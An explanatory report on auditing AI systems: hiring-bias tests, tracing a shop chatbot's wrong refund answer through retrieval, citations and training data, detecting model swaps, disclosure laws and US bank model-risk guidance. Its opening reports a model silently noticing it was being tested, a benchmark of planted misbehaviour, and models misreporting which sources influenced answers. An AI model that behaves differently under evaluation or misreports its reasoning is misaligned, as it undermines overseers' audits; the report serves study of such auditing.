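*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for translating a language model's activations into words. It trains two copies of the model, one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from that description. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the more information the description must contain. Descriptions can include a user's gender or occupation when the model could have inferred it from context, so the method might reveal that a screening model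 had worked out an anonymous applicant's gender. But this would show only that the information was readable from the activations, not that it affected the model's decision.

This training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, so the researchers checked important findings with other methods. They used the translator on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model had registered that it was being tested but its output did not mention this. On a benchmark similar to the 2025 auditing game, AI agents using the translator could uncover a model's planted misbehaviour even without access to that model's training data.

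Hiring audits could also be unreliable if models recognise them as tests without saying so. A bare résumé with two contrasting names looks much more like a bias test than a prompt full of company details. Karvonen and Marks did not show that this explains why the simple tests found so little bias, but they point out that it is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a model is unbiased or is complying because it recognises a test.

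### Hosted models and downloaded weights

Companies that use a hosted model, which runs on the provider's servers, normally have only black-box access, so some of these methods are closed to them:

| Method | Hosted model | Model whose weights the company has |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing decisions on paired résumés | Yes | Yes |
| Instructions against bias | Yes | Yes |
| Reading written reasoning | If the provider shows it | Yes |
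| Probes on activations | No | Yes |
| Activation patching | No | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoders and text translators | No | Yes, but the company must train one or find one made for that model |
| Editing race and gender directions | No | Yes |

Karvonen and Marks faced the same restriction. They could only prompt the commercial models, so they made all their internal edits on the four open-weight ones. A provider could run these edits for its customers or offer them as a setting, but the study does not show how well the edits would work on the commercial models.

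An employer with a hosted model can still run the test that exposed the bias. It can take past résumés, change the names, and send the model each version with the exact prompt its recruiters use, including the text from its careers page. If a gap appears, the employer can try other wording, remove details such as colleges, or stop using the model for that decision. It would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the prompt or the provider updated the model.

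An employer that switches to an open-weight model can edit the model's activations as well, but it must run the model and test for side effects itself. It also takes on part of the provider's role, and could find it harder to argue that the vendor is responsible for any remaining bias.

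## Tracing a result to training data, company documents and logs

An employer can test a screening model for bias by changing the name on a résumé, but when a chatbot gives a customer wrong information, the company has to find out where that statement came from. Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer she has 60 days to return a coat, when the real limit is 30. She tries to return it on day 45, and the shop refuses to refund her.

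The shop did not build the language model behind its chatbot. Its software searches the shop's documents for passages relevant to the question, then sends them to a hosted model together with the question and some standing instructions. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. The "60 days" could have come from several places:

- a retrieved document, such as an old returns policy that nobody deleted
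- the instructions, if someone extended the limit for Christmas and forgot to change it back
- a new version of the model, which handles the same material differently
- the model's training data, which may include other shops' rules or old copies of this shop's website

### The records the shop would need

The shop has to answer the customer's complaint, but it may not have the evidence to explain the mistake. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, a November 2026 article for the privacy association IAPP, Piernot and Ana Jankov argue that this is common. As in hiring, several companies may each hold part of the evidence. Companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents or settings that shaped a particular result.

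| Possible source of "60 days" | Record needed | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved document | The text and version of every passage sent to the model | Ask again without the passage |
| Instructions | The full prompt, and the date of each change to it | Ask again without the instruction |
| New model version | The exact version and settings used for the reply | Ask the old and new versions the same question |
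| Training data | The training data itself, or the provider's help | Ask the model with no documents or instructions, then search the data |

Piernot also lists thresholds and post-processing among the things logs leave out. A threshold might set how closely a passage must match the question before the software includes it. Post-processing happens after the model has replied. If the model wrote "60 days for members" and another program shortened this to "60 days", the shop would need the original reply to discover that the model was right.

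Even where the law makes a company keep logs, a list of questions and replies would not be enough for these checks. The shop also needs to have saved the records beforehand, because it may since have edited its documents and the provider may have withdrawn the old model.

### Retrieved documents and citations

A system that retrieves documents can fail because the search fetches the wrong ones or because the model misuses the right ones. *AI Assurance* (2026), a strategy for testing companies' AI systems, recommends measuring these failures separately. If the search returned an old returns policy, the shop can delete it, but if it returned only the current policy, which says 30 days, the shop has to look elsewhere for the cause.

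Many chatbots cite the passages they were given, but a company investigating an answer still has to check those citations because they can be wrong. *EvidenT* (2026) describes a month-long pilot of a company assistant in which some claims did not match the documents cited, and some citations were hard to verify.

A citation can also point to a document that supports the answer but did not produce it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the claim, and faithful if the model relied on that document. It reports that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. The shop's chatbot might cite a page about Christmas gifts that mentions 60 days, when the figure came from an old policy. The shop would then correct the gift page, but the chatbot might keep giving the wrong limit.

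Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, made a more controlled measurement of how easily citations go astray:

1. A model answers a question from five passages and cites one passage for each sentence.
2. The researchers copy four consecutive words from one of those sentences into a passage that the model did not cite for it.
3. They ask the question again and check whether the model now cites the altered passage for that sentence.

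In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. The researchers then added four words of its answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, although the article about Ledger was still available.

The citation moved for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. The copying caused these moves, because the model would not have cited the altered passage for those claims without the added words. The 57% figure is hard to compare with these results because the earlier experiment used a different model, lacked this control and counted only answers that repeated the copied words.

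Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model told to answer from the passages could reasonably cite the cartoon summary once the words are in it, because the summary then does contain the claim. They tested only one small model, with 7 billion weights, and three search agents that others had trained from it by rewarding correct answers. None of the three cited more faithfully than the original model.

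Such mistakes may occur partly because models use a shortcut when citing. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave a model from Meta with 8 billion weights each question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, and then copied activations between the two runs. Whether the model cited the document depended heavily on the same name appearing in the document and the question, such as "Uganda" in a question about its capital. The activations at the answer mattered less than the researchers had expected. If the shop's model works similarly, it might cite a page mainly because the page mentions coats.

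### Asking again without the document

A more direct test of whether a document mattered is to remove it and ask the question again. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) do this four times for each piece of information, because a model can give different answers to the same question. They count the information as influential if the model gave the answer it supports when the information was present, but gave that answer at most once in the four attempts without it. If the answer comes back three or four times, they count the information as not influential, and if it comes back twice, they leave the case undecided.

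If the shop removes the old policy and the chatbot then says "30 days" all four times, the old policy made the difference. If the chatbot still says "60 days" every time, something else was enough to produce the answer, but the old policy may have been enough too. For example, if the instructions also mention 60 days, removing only one of the two leaves the other in place, so neither looks influential. The shop would have to remove both to discover this.

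The same test works for the instructions, but only if the shop kept the exact prompt it used that day, because it cannot reconstruct the mistake from a prompt that someone has since corrected.

The shop could also ask the chatbot what it relied on. Zhou and colleagues tested how well this works on eleven of the most advanced models, using quiz questions to which a user had suggested an answer. They scored each model by averaging the share it credited of suggestions that influenced its answer and the share it correctly left out of those that didn't. The models scored between 0.50, the score for guessing, and 0.66.

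Nine of the models credited the user in only 1–31% of the cases where the user's suggestion had changed the answer. GPT-5.5 credited the user in 55% of those cases, but also in 23% of the cases where the suggestion had made no difference. The figures might differ for company documents, but a chatbot's account of its own sources seems too unreliable to settle a complaint.

Zhou and colleagues raised the scores of four smaller models to between 0.85 and 0.90 by training them on the results of removal tests. The training helped with several kinds of information but hardly at all with notes in the system prompt, where companies usually put their instructions. One of the trained models reported relying on such notes in only 20% of the cases where the notes had mattered. The researchers recommend rerunning the model when the stakes are high.

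### Whether the provider changed the model

If the documents and instructions have not changed, the shop may suspect that the model has changed. Some providers let customers request a fixed version of a model, so the shop can ask the old and new versions the same question. With other providers, it has to infer a change from the replies.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two sets of replies to the same prompts, one from the hosted service and one from the genuine model. Their measure is called maximum mean discrepancy. It uses a function k that scores how similar two replies are. If x and x′ are replies from the service and y and y′ are replies from the genuine model, its square is

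average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Suppose replies from the same source have an average similarity of 0.8, and replies from different sources also average 0.8. The result is 0.8 + 0.8 − (2 × 0.8) = 0, which is no sign of a difference. If replies from different sources average only 0.6, the result is 0.8 + 0.8 − (2 × 0.6) = 0.4. The tester then has to check how often a gap this large would arise by chance.

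With an average of ten replies per prompt, the test detected a typical alteration about three times in four (a median power of 77.4%). In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 of them gave replies that differed statistically from those of the models Meta had released. The providers may have compressed a model to save money or added a watermark to its output, so the differences do not prove that they cheated.

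A provider can make cheating harder to detect by sending only some requests to a cheaper model, or by recognising test questions and answering those with the real one (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*). *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses the first tactic. It checks for an excess of replies that the genuine model would be unlikely to write, while allowing for differences in how honest providers run the same model. It met its target for false alarms on all 26 honest services tested, and it detected a provider that replaced the model for 10% of requests. Detection took a few hundred requests and cost cents.

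Such tests usually need a copy of the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes another test and says that this requirement limits the test to models whose weights are public. A shop using a closed model could save a few hundred replies when it launches its chatbot and compare them with new ones later. This could reveal a later change, but not whether the provider supplied the promised model at launch.

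Cai and colleagues suggest secure hardware that can certify which model is running, although the provider would have to adopt it and accept some loss of performance. For an ordinary shop, a contract requiring notice of every new version would probably be more practical. If the shop learned that the model had changed, it would still have to compare the two versions' answers to the customer's question to judge whether the change caused the mistake about refunds.

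### Searching open training data

If the model still outputs "60 days" when the shop asks about its returns policy without supplying any documents or instructions, the figure comes from the model's weights, and so from its training. The shop can probably fix the mistake by including the current policy in every prompt, without tracing the figure to a particular text. Such tracing matters more to someone whose private or copyrighted material may be in the training data, or to a company that has trained a model on its own records.

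*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds passages in a language model's reply that appear word for word in its training data. This search is possible for OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), because the institute publishes the training data. For the largest model the tool covered at the time, the data came to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

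Reading all of this for every reply would take far too long, so the tool uses an index called a suffix array. The index lists every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. To find a phrase, the tool looks in the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the phrase, and repeats. About 40 such steps are enough to search each part of the index. The tool then processes a reply as follows:

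1. It finds the longest stretches of the reply that appear word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps the most distinctive ones. To measure this, it multiplies together how common each token is, so long phrases with unusual words score lowest. It keeps one stretch for every 20 tokens in the reply.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents containing each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches and repeated documents.
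5. It ranks the documents by how well their words match the user's question and the reply.

The first three steps, which need the most computing, took 4.46 seconds on average for replies that averaged 458 tokens. When Liu and colleagues used another language model to rate the results, it rated 63% of the top-ranked documents as relevant.

If the chatbot ran on OLMo, the tool might highlight "return your coat within 60 days of purchase" and show ten clothing shops' websites. Each could have contributed to the mistake, but so could thousands of other pages, and the model might have written the same sentence without any of them. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the reply, or even as evidence for it.

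The tool can also miss the real source because it looks only for exact matches. A page giving customers "two months to send items back" would not match "60 days". *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found the same weakness with computer code. Each renamed variable interrupts the match, and the true source no longer ranks first for longer pieces of code.

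Searching for similar meaning instead of identical words can return too many documents. *DataDignity* (2026) points out that a very similar document may not be the one that supplied the crucial fact. In tests that included disguised and indirect questions, the paper's trained method ranked the right document in its top ten 52.2% of the time, compared with 37.3% for the method it improved on.

### Estimating the effect of one text

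The surest way to find out whether a training text mattered would be to train the model again without it. Influence functions, which come from 1970s statistics, estimate the result without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the score of a training text z for an answer z′ as

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, which is lower when the model assigns a text a higher probability. The gradient, ∇L, lists how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. H, the Hessian, describes how the gradient changes as the weights change, averaged over the training data. Multiplying the inverse of H by the gradient for z estimates the direction and relative size of the shift in the weights if z were missing from the training data. Multiplying the result by the gradient for z′ converts that shift into a change in the loss on the answer. A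 positive score means the answer would be less probable without z.

Take a toy model with a single weight, w, which learns a return period by averaging 100 web pages. Ninety pages say 30 days and ten say 60, so w is 33. If the loss on a page that says z days is ½(w − z)², the gradient is w − z and H is 1. For the answer "60 days" and a page that says 60, the score is

(33 − 60) × 1 × (33 − 60) = 729

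Dividing by the 100 pages predicts that the loss would rise by 7.29 if that page were missing. Retraining without it would raise the loss by 7.40, so the estimate is close. For a page that says 30 days, the score is −27 × 3 = −81, because training on that page moved the model away from the answer "60 days".

For a large language model, H would have a row and a column for each of billions of weights, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training ended with the loss at a minimum, which is rarely true of such models. After the usual corrections for this, the score no longer estimates the effect of removing a text and retraining.

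Sindlinger and colleagues tested how well the approximations work by training small models with and without the sentences that support certain facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They took facts that a model had learned only when those sentences were present and checked whether influence functions ranked the sentences highly. At most 35% of the ten top-ranked sentences mentioned both halves of the fact in one collection of texts, and at most 26% did in Wikipedia. With one method, two-thirds of the top sentences from Wikipedia mentioned only one half, such as Warsaw but not Poland. The methods did better on grammar, reaching 86% for one construction.

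The problem seems to persist in larger models. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study of models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, in which documents supporting a fact ranked in the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases.

Influence functions can perform poorly even when a company has trained a model further on a small set of its own examples. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested them on models trained further on 250 examples, 20 of them harmful. When a model gave a harmful reply, they checked whether each method identified a harmful example as the most influential. The best influence function was right 7.3% of the time on one model and 21.2% on another. Looking for examples that produced similar activations was right at least 96% of the time, though harmful examples resemble one another, which makes this an easy task for a method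 based on similarity.

Influence functions also work less well when many texts repeat the same information. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) notes that they may miss a group of texts that matters only when the whole group is removed. In the toy model, deleting one of the ten pages with the 60-day figure lowers w from 33 to about 32.7, while deleting all ten lowers it to 30. A return period that appears on thousands of web pages may have no single source.

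Adding up the scores over many texts may be more useful. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes researchers who did this to learn which kinds of text shape a model's ability to interpret people's beliefs and emotions. These totals could guide the choice of training data, but the shop could not use them to find the page that misled its chatbot.

### Testing whether a closed model saw a text

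The providers of most commercial models do not publish their training data. Someone who suspects that a provider used a particular text can try membership inference, which looks for signs of the text in the model's behaviour. Most such tests need the probability that the model gives to each word. These probabilities tend to be slightly higher if the model was trained on the text, but some texts, such as a shop's standard terms for returns, are predictable even if it was not.

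To prove its case, the shop would have to show that a model not trained on its page would rarely produce such a result. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) explains that this requires knowing the test's false-positive rate. Researchers can measure this rate by training models with and without a text, but an outsider cannot retrain a commercial model.

A common substitute is to compare the text with texts published after the model's training ended. The newer texts may differ in topic or style, so a test can appear to detect training data when it is only telling old texts from new ones. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which simple classifiers with no access to the model outperformed the reported tests on several collections built this way.

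Banaei and colleagues avoided this problem by repeating an official stage of OLMo's training with their own documents added. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by type, length and difficulty, then randomly chose one from each pair to add. They compared the resulting model with Ai2's original, which was trained without these documents. For documents that appeared once in training, the test reached an AUROC of 0.767, where guessing scores 0.5. But when it was limited to wrongly flagging 1% of the documents left out of training, it identified only 3.8% of those included.

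Suppose a publisher tests 10,000 pages, of which a provider used 100 for training. At those rates, the test would flag about four of the 100 and 99 of the other 9,900, so nearly all the flags would be wrong. Refining the score and setting a separate threshold for each type of document raised the detection rate to 31.4%, but no outsider would have such a good comparison model. Tests without any comparison model scored within 0.07 of guessing. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) trained many comparison models, but their tests still scored below 0.7 in practical settings.

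Repetition and large collections make the evidence much stronger. Banaei and colleagues could detect most scientific papers once the model had been trained on them four to eight times. With 13 matched pairs of documents, they had an 80% chance of detecting a collection's use, though this again required a close comparison model. A publisher with thousands of articles is therefore more likely to be able to detect the use of its work than a shop with one returns page. If other websites had copied that page, a positive result might not show whether the provider had used the shop's own copy. It also wouldn't show that the page caused the wrong answer.

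### What developers must publish

Disclosure by developers would remove some of this guesswork. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's July 2025 template for the summary covers the main public datasets, whether the provider licensed other data, and the internet domains from which it took the most content. The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and providers of older ones have until August 2027. The Act gave the Commission power to enforce this duty from August 2026.

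California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI available to people in the state to post a general summary of their datasets. The summary must cover twelve topics, as Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) explains, including the sources of the data and whether it contains personal information.

Elon Musk's xAI sued to block California's training data law shortly before it took effect. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI argued that its datasets are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public". It also brought claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution, as IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) reports.

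On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend California's AI training data law, AB 2013, during xAI's case against it, finding that xAI had not shown that it was likely to win (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and the law stays in force unless a court blocks it. CAIDP, an organisation that supports the law, expected the appeal court's opinion later in 2026 and said that Anthropic and OpenAI were among the companies already working to comply (*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, 2026).

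xAI's objection seems stronger against publishing the datasets themselves than against a general summary. But a general summary is also of little use for tracing a particular answer. The shop might learn that a provider had collected pages from its website, but not which pages, or whether they included the old returns policy. The rules also depend on developers following them. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, accuse large developers of failing to do so.

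Companies seem to volunteer little information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition of a yearly survey, scored developers on 100 indicators and found that the average score had fallen from 58 in 2024 to 40. Training data was among the subjects on which they disclosed least. Some of the fall may reflect stricter scoring and a different group of companies. According to the survey's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the new edition made several indicators harder to satisfy and covered 13 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time.

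## US guidance to banks on checking their models

A bank can test whether a credit model is accurate by lending money and comparing the model's scores with who repays, even if it cannot explain why the model gave someone a low score. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, included this comparison in broader guidance on checking models. Bankers know the guidance as SR 11-7, the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017.

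The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model as a quantitative method that uses theories and assumptions to turn data into numerical estimates. Model risk is the harm that can follow when a bank relies on a faulty model or misuses a sound one. The main safeguard is "effective challenge", in which objective, informed people look for a model's weaknesses and get them corrected. According to the guidance, effective challenge depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence.

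### How the checks work on a credit model

Suppose a bank uses a neural network to estimate the chance that a personal loan applicant will default, and nobody at the bank can explain its individual estimates.

The bank first lists the model in an inventory of models it is using, is developing or has recently retired. If the credit card department starts using the score too, a reviewer can see from the entry that nobody has tested it on card customers.

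Validators who neither built the model nor use it check it, including its design and the choice of data. They might notice that one input is the number of calls a customer has had from the bank's debt collectors. Borrowers get those calls after falling behind, so the input makes the model look excellent on old loans but is useless for new applicants. The validators can spot this in the list of inputs without examining the model's weights.

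The comparison with real outcomes comes next. In back-testing, the bank checks the model's forecasts against a period that the developers did not use to build it. Here are invented results for 10,000 loans:

| Risk group | Loans | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6,000 | 120 (2%) | 126 |
| Medium | 3,000 | 180 (6%) | 186 |
| High | 1,000 | 150 (15%) | 240 |

If borrowers default independently of one another, chance would typically shift each figure by 11 to 13. The low and medium groups are well within that range, but the high-risk group had 90 more defaults than predicted. The bank can raise its estimates for high-risk borrowers, stop lending to them or rebuild the model, even though it still does not know why the model underestimates their defaults.

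Defaults can take a year or more to appear, so the bank also has to monitor the model in the meantime. It can run an older, simpler scorecard alongside the model. If the two usually give different results for 50 of every 1,000 applicants, and one month they differ on 300, staff can investigate before any of the new loans default. The 2011 guidance also told banks to review every model at least once a year.

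The board of directors and senior managers were responsible for all this. Directors had to make sure the bank took no more model risk than they were willing to accept. If staff lacked the data for a proper check, they had to tell senior managers, who could restrict the model's use or rely on other models as well.

These checks can give a bank good evidence that a model works for the borrowers the bank accepts, but much less evidence about the people it refuses. The bank never learns whether those people would have repaid, and overall results are unlikely to expose a false record for one applicant. A model could also predict defaults well and still lead the bank to refuse one ethnic group far more often than another. The guidance was mainly meant to protect banks, and the harms it listed were financial loss, poor decisions and damage to a bank's reputation. In June 2025 the Federal Reserve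 stopped considering reputation in its examinations.

### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13.

| Subject | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that produce estimates | Only complex ones, leaving out simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them |
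| Which banks | All, according to their size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| How often to check | At least once a year | Depends on the model, its use and how often it changes |
| Inventory | Banks should keep one | "Common industry practice" |
| Board of directors | Keeps model risk within its tolerance | No specific task |

Under the guidance, a neural network that predicts defaults still counts as a model, but a rule that refuses anyone with two missed payments probably does not, even though it can turn away as many people. Smaller banks may still need the guidance if they use many complex models or do unusual business. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 instructions to examiners on credit scoring models, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

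How closely a bank should check a model now depends on the model's "materiality", which combines how much business relies on it with what the bank uses it for. A model behind $5 billion of mortgages needs rigorous checks. For one that predicts how many customers will visit a branch, the bank may only need to note that it exists, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it more important. This is a sensible way to allocate validators' time, but materiality measures a model's importance to the bank. A large bank might consider a model for $500 loans immaterial even though it matters a great deal to the people refused loans.

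The agencies have also become more flexible about opaque models. In 2011 they wanted documentation detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it operates. They now accept that examining a model's theory may be less practical than measuring its interpretability or comparing it with other models.

The biggest change may be that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote adds that the agencies can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound" practice. So an examiner who finds that a bank has not back-tested its credit model for three years cannot criticise the bank for that alone.

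The OCC went further in August 2026 by restricting when its examiners can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal notice telling a bank to fix a problem. According to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*, examiners can issue the notice only if the bank's practice meets a set standard, and they must tailor the notice to factors related to financial risk.

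### Generative and agentic AI

The 2026 guidance does not cover generative AI, such as language models, or agentic AI, which can take actions by itself. The agencies excluded these systems as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other kinds of AI. If a bank paired a language model with a Bayesian network, as Leonelli proposes, the guidance would probably apply only to the Bayesian network.

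The agencies' reason is a good argument against writing detailed rules. Some of the usual checks also don't suit language models well, because a model can answer the same question differently each time, and a reply to a customer has no later outcome as clear as a loan default. But it is less obvious why general advice to test a system independently and monitor it should not apply.

Banks still have obligations when they use these systems. The agencies expect a bank to use its existing risk management to decide what controls it needs, and it must still follow the law whatever software it uses, including the duty to give refused borrowers specific reasons. Chris Stanley makes a similar point in American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, arguing that the agencies left these systems out of the guidance because no fixed framework could keep pace with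 them.

In April the agencies also promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" about model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They do not appear to have done so. The OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026) lists no such request up to 2 December, but the list skips two numbers and may be incomplete.

On 4 November 2026 the OCC (2026) published a framework for its examiners to use when reviewing banks' use of "Super Intelligence", the government's new term for AI. It described the framework as mainly relevant to generative and agentic systems. The framework suggests stricter controls where a failure would do more harm, however simple the technology. For example, a basic rule-following agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

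*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists other factors a bank may consider, including the effect on customers, whether a decision can be reversed and whether anyone can explain it. According to the summary, the ordinary principles for models "may be instructive", with changes for systems that give varying answers or that a provider keeps updating.

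Like the April guidance, the framework creates no enforceable standards. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Banks will probably still read it closely, because it indicates what examiners may ask. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that regulators were already raising AI in routine examinations by June.

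### When a vendor will not show its model

Many banks buy models from vendors that keep the code, data or method secret. Rebecca McKenzie (2026) warns in *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors* that banks are becoming accountable for systems they did not design and have "no real insight into".

The 2011 guidance told banks to validate purchased models in the same way as their own. The 2026 expectations, which the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes as "streamlined", are still demanding. A bank should understand a vendor model's design, development data and performance. It should also monitor the model, compare its results with outcomes and justify any changes made to suit the bank. The agencies do not explain how a bank can understand data that the vendor refuses to describe.

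A bank in this position can still test the model on its own loan records. Suppose it sends the vendor 5,000 past applications from people who received loans, 300 of whom later defaulted. The 1,000 borrowers rated riskiest by the vendor's model include 180 of the defaulters, while the 1,000 rated riskiest by the bank's own scorecard include 150. The bank has learned, with only black-box access, that the vendor's model is better at finding bad risks in this sample. The loans must not have been part of the vendor's training data, or the test will overstate the model's accuracy.

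The bank can also hire an outside expert to examine the model under a confidentiality agreement, since the guidance allows outside parties to validate models. If the vendor refuses that too, the bank could use the score only for small loans, or have staff decide cases where the score and the bank's own scorecard disagree. The bank should repeat its tests whenever the vendor updates the model, and may need checks like those for hosted models to detect unannounced updates.

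None of this provides the reasons the bank must give a borrower it turns down. If the vendor supplies only a score, the bank may have to find another vendor, however well the model performs.

On 11 September 2026, the agencies proposed new guidance on vendors that would make it easier for banks to accept missing information. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that a bank could decide that other factors make up for what a vendor will not share. It could also join other banks in a consortium to manage such risks, or consider work by auditors and consultants. The consortium seems the most promising option, because several banks together have more bargaining power and more loan records to test a model on. Each bank would remain liable for what its vendors do in regulated business. This guidance would also be non-binding.

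Supervisors can also put pressure on vendors directly. On the same day, they proposed closer oversight of core providers, the companies that run banks' basic account systems. They complained that these companies sometimes give banks little transparency (Campbell 2026, *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*). Secrecy can also limit what banks tell vendors. In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association (CBA) asked the government to let banks share supervisory information with vendors when they need a vendor's help to answer an examiner.

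### Principles without penalties

Bankers have welcomed the lighter approach. Rob Nichols, the president of the American Bankers Association, thanked the agencies for "necessary, practical and actionable updates" (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). Stanley makes the better case for it, arguing that the old guidance dealt with the risk of using bad models, while the new guidance also accounts for the risk of not using models.

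That risk can be large. If the burden of validation had kept a bank from replacing logistic regression with a random forest in Pratama and Tseng's tests, hundreds of good borrowers would have been worse off. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Patrick Harker (2026) adds that even without new rules, examiners already have some tools to ensure AI systems operate safely.

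Critics object to the gap in coverage and the loss of pressure on banks. An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, argues that bankers have to sort out many concerns about AI for themselves, especially about agents. In October 2026 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports the warning that these policies could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with risks from AI. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general also want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies.

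The critics' case seems strongest where a model's mistakes cost the bank little. A bank that underestimates defaults loses money, so it has its own reasons to fix the model, although deposit insurance means its owners do not bear every loss. When it wrongly refuses a good borrower, it loses only the interest it would have earned, and it never finds out about that loss. A validator who wanted to delay a profitable model to protect such applicants could once warn colleagues that an examiner might object. That warning is now less persuasive unless the validator can point to a broken law or a danger to the bank.

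*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state regulators supervise about 79% of US banks, and that in September 2026 their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI. Many of those banks are probably well below the $30 billion mark, so state examiners may ask about models that the federal guidance largely leaves to the banks.

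## Colorado and the European Union rewrite their rules for companies that use AI

In 2024, Colorado passed a broad law requiring companies to check the AI systems they use in important decisions about people. The state repealed that law before it took effect and replaced it with a narrower one that starts on 1 January 2027. The European Union has kept its own broad rules but postponed most of them.

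### What Colorado's first law would have required

The 2024 Act, Senate Bill 24-205, covered AI systems that were a substantial factor in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans, education, insurance and health care. It required deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by these systems, including unintended discrimination. Most deployers would have had to:

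- run a programme for finding and reducing the risk of discrimination
- assess each system's impact every year, and again within 90 days of a major change
- tell the attorney general within 90 days if they found that a system had discriminated

For example, a property company that used tenant-screening software would have had to consider whether the software was likely to turn away disabled applicants unfairly, even if nobody had complained. The Act also gave people the right to be notified, to get reasons for a refusal, to have their data corrected and to appeal.

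Governor Jared Polis signed the Act but told legislators he had reservations. He thought compliance would be complicated, and he objected that the Act regulated the results of using AI whether or not anyone intended to discriminate. Businesses criticised the risk programmes and impact assessments in particular, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM. Legislators postponed the Act from February to June 2026 while they tried to agree on changes.

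In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's original AI law, and on 27 April a federal court temporarily barred its enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, also had reason to delay enforcement because a replacement was being prepared. A working group backed by Governor Polis had proposed a narrower law in March, and Polis signed a new law on 14 May. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the new law leaves out the duty of reasonable care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments.

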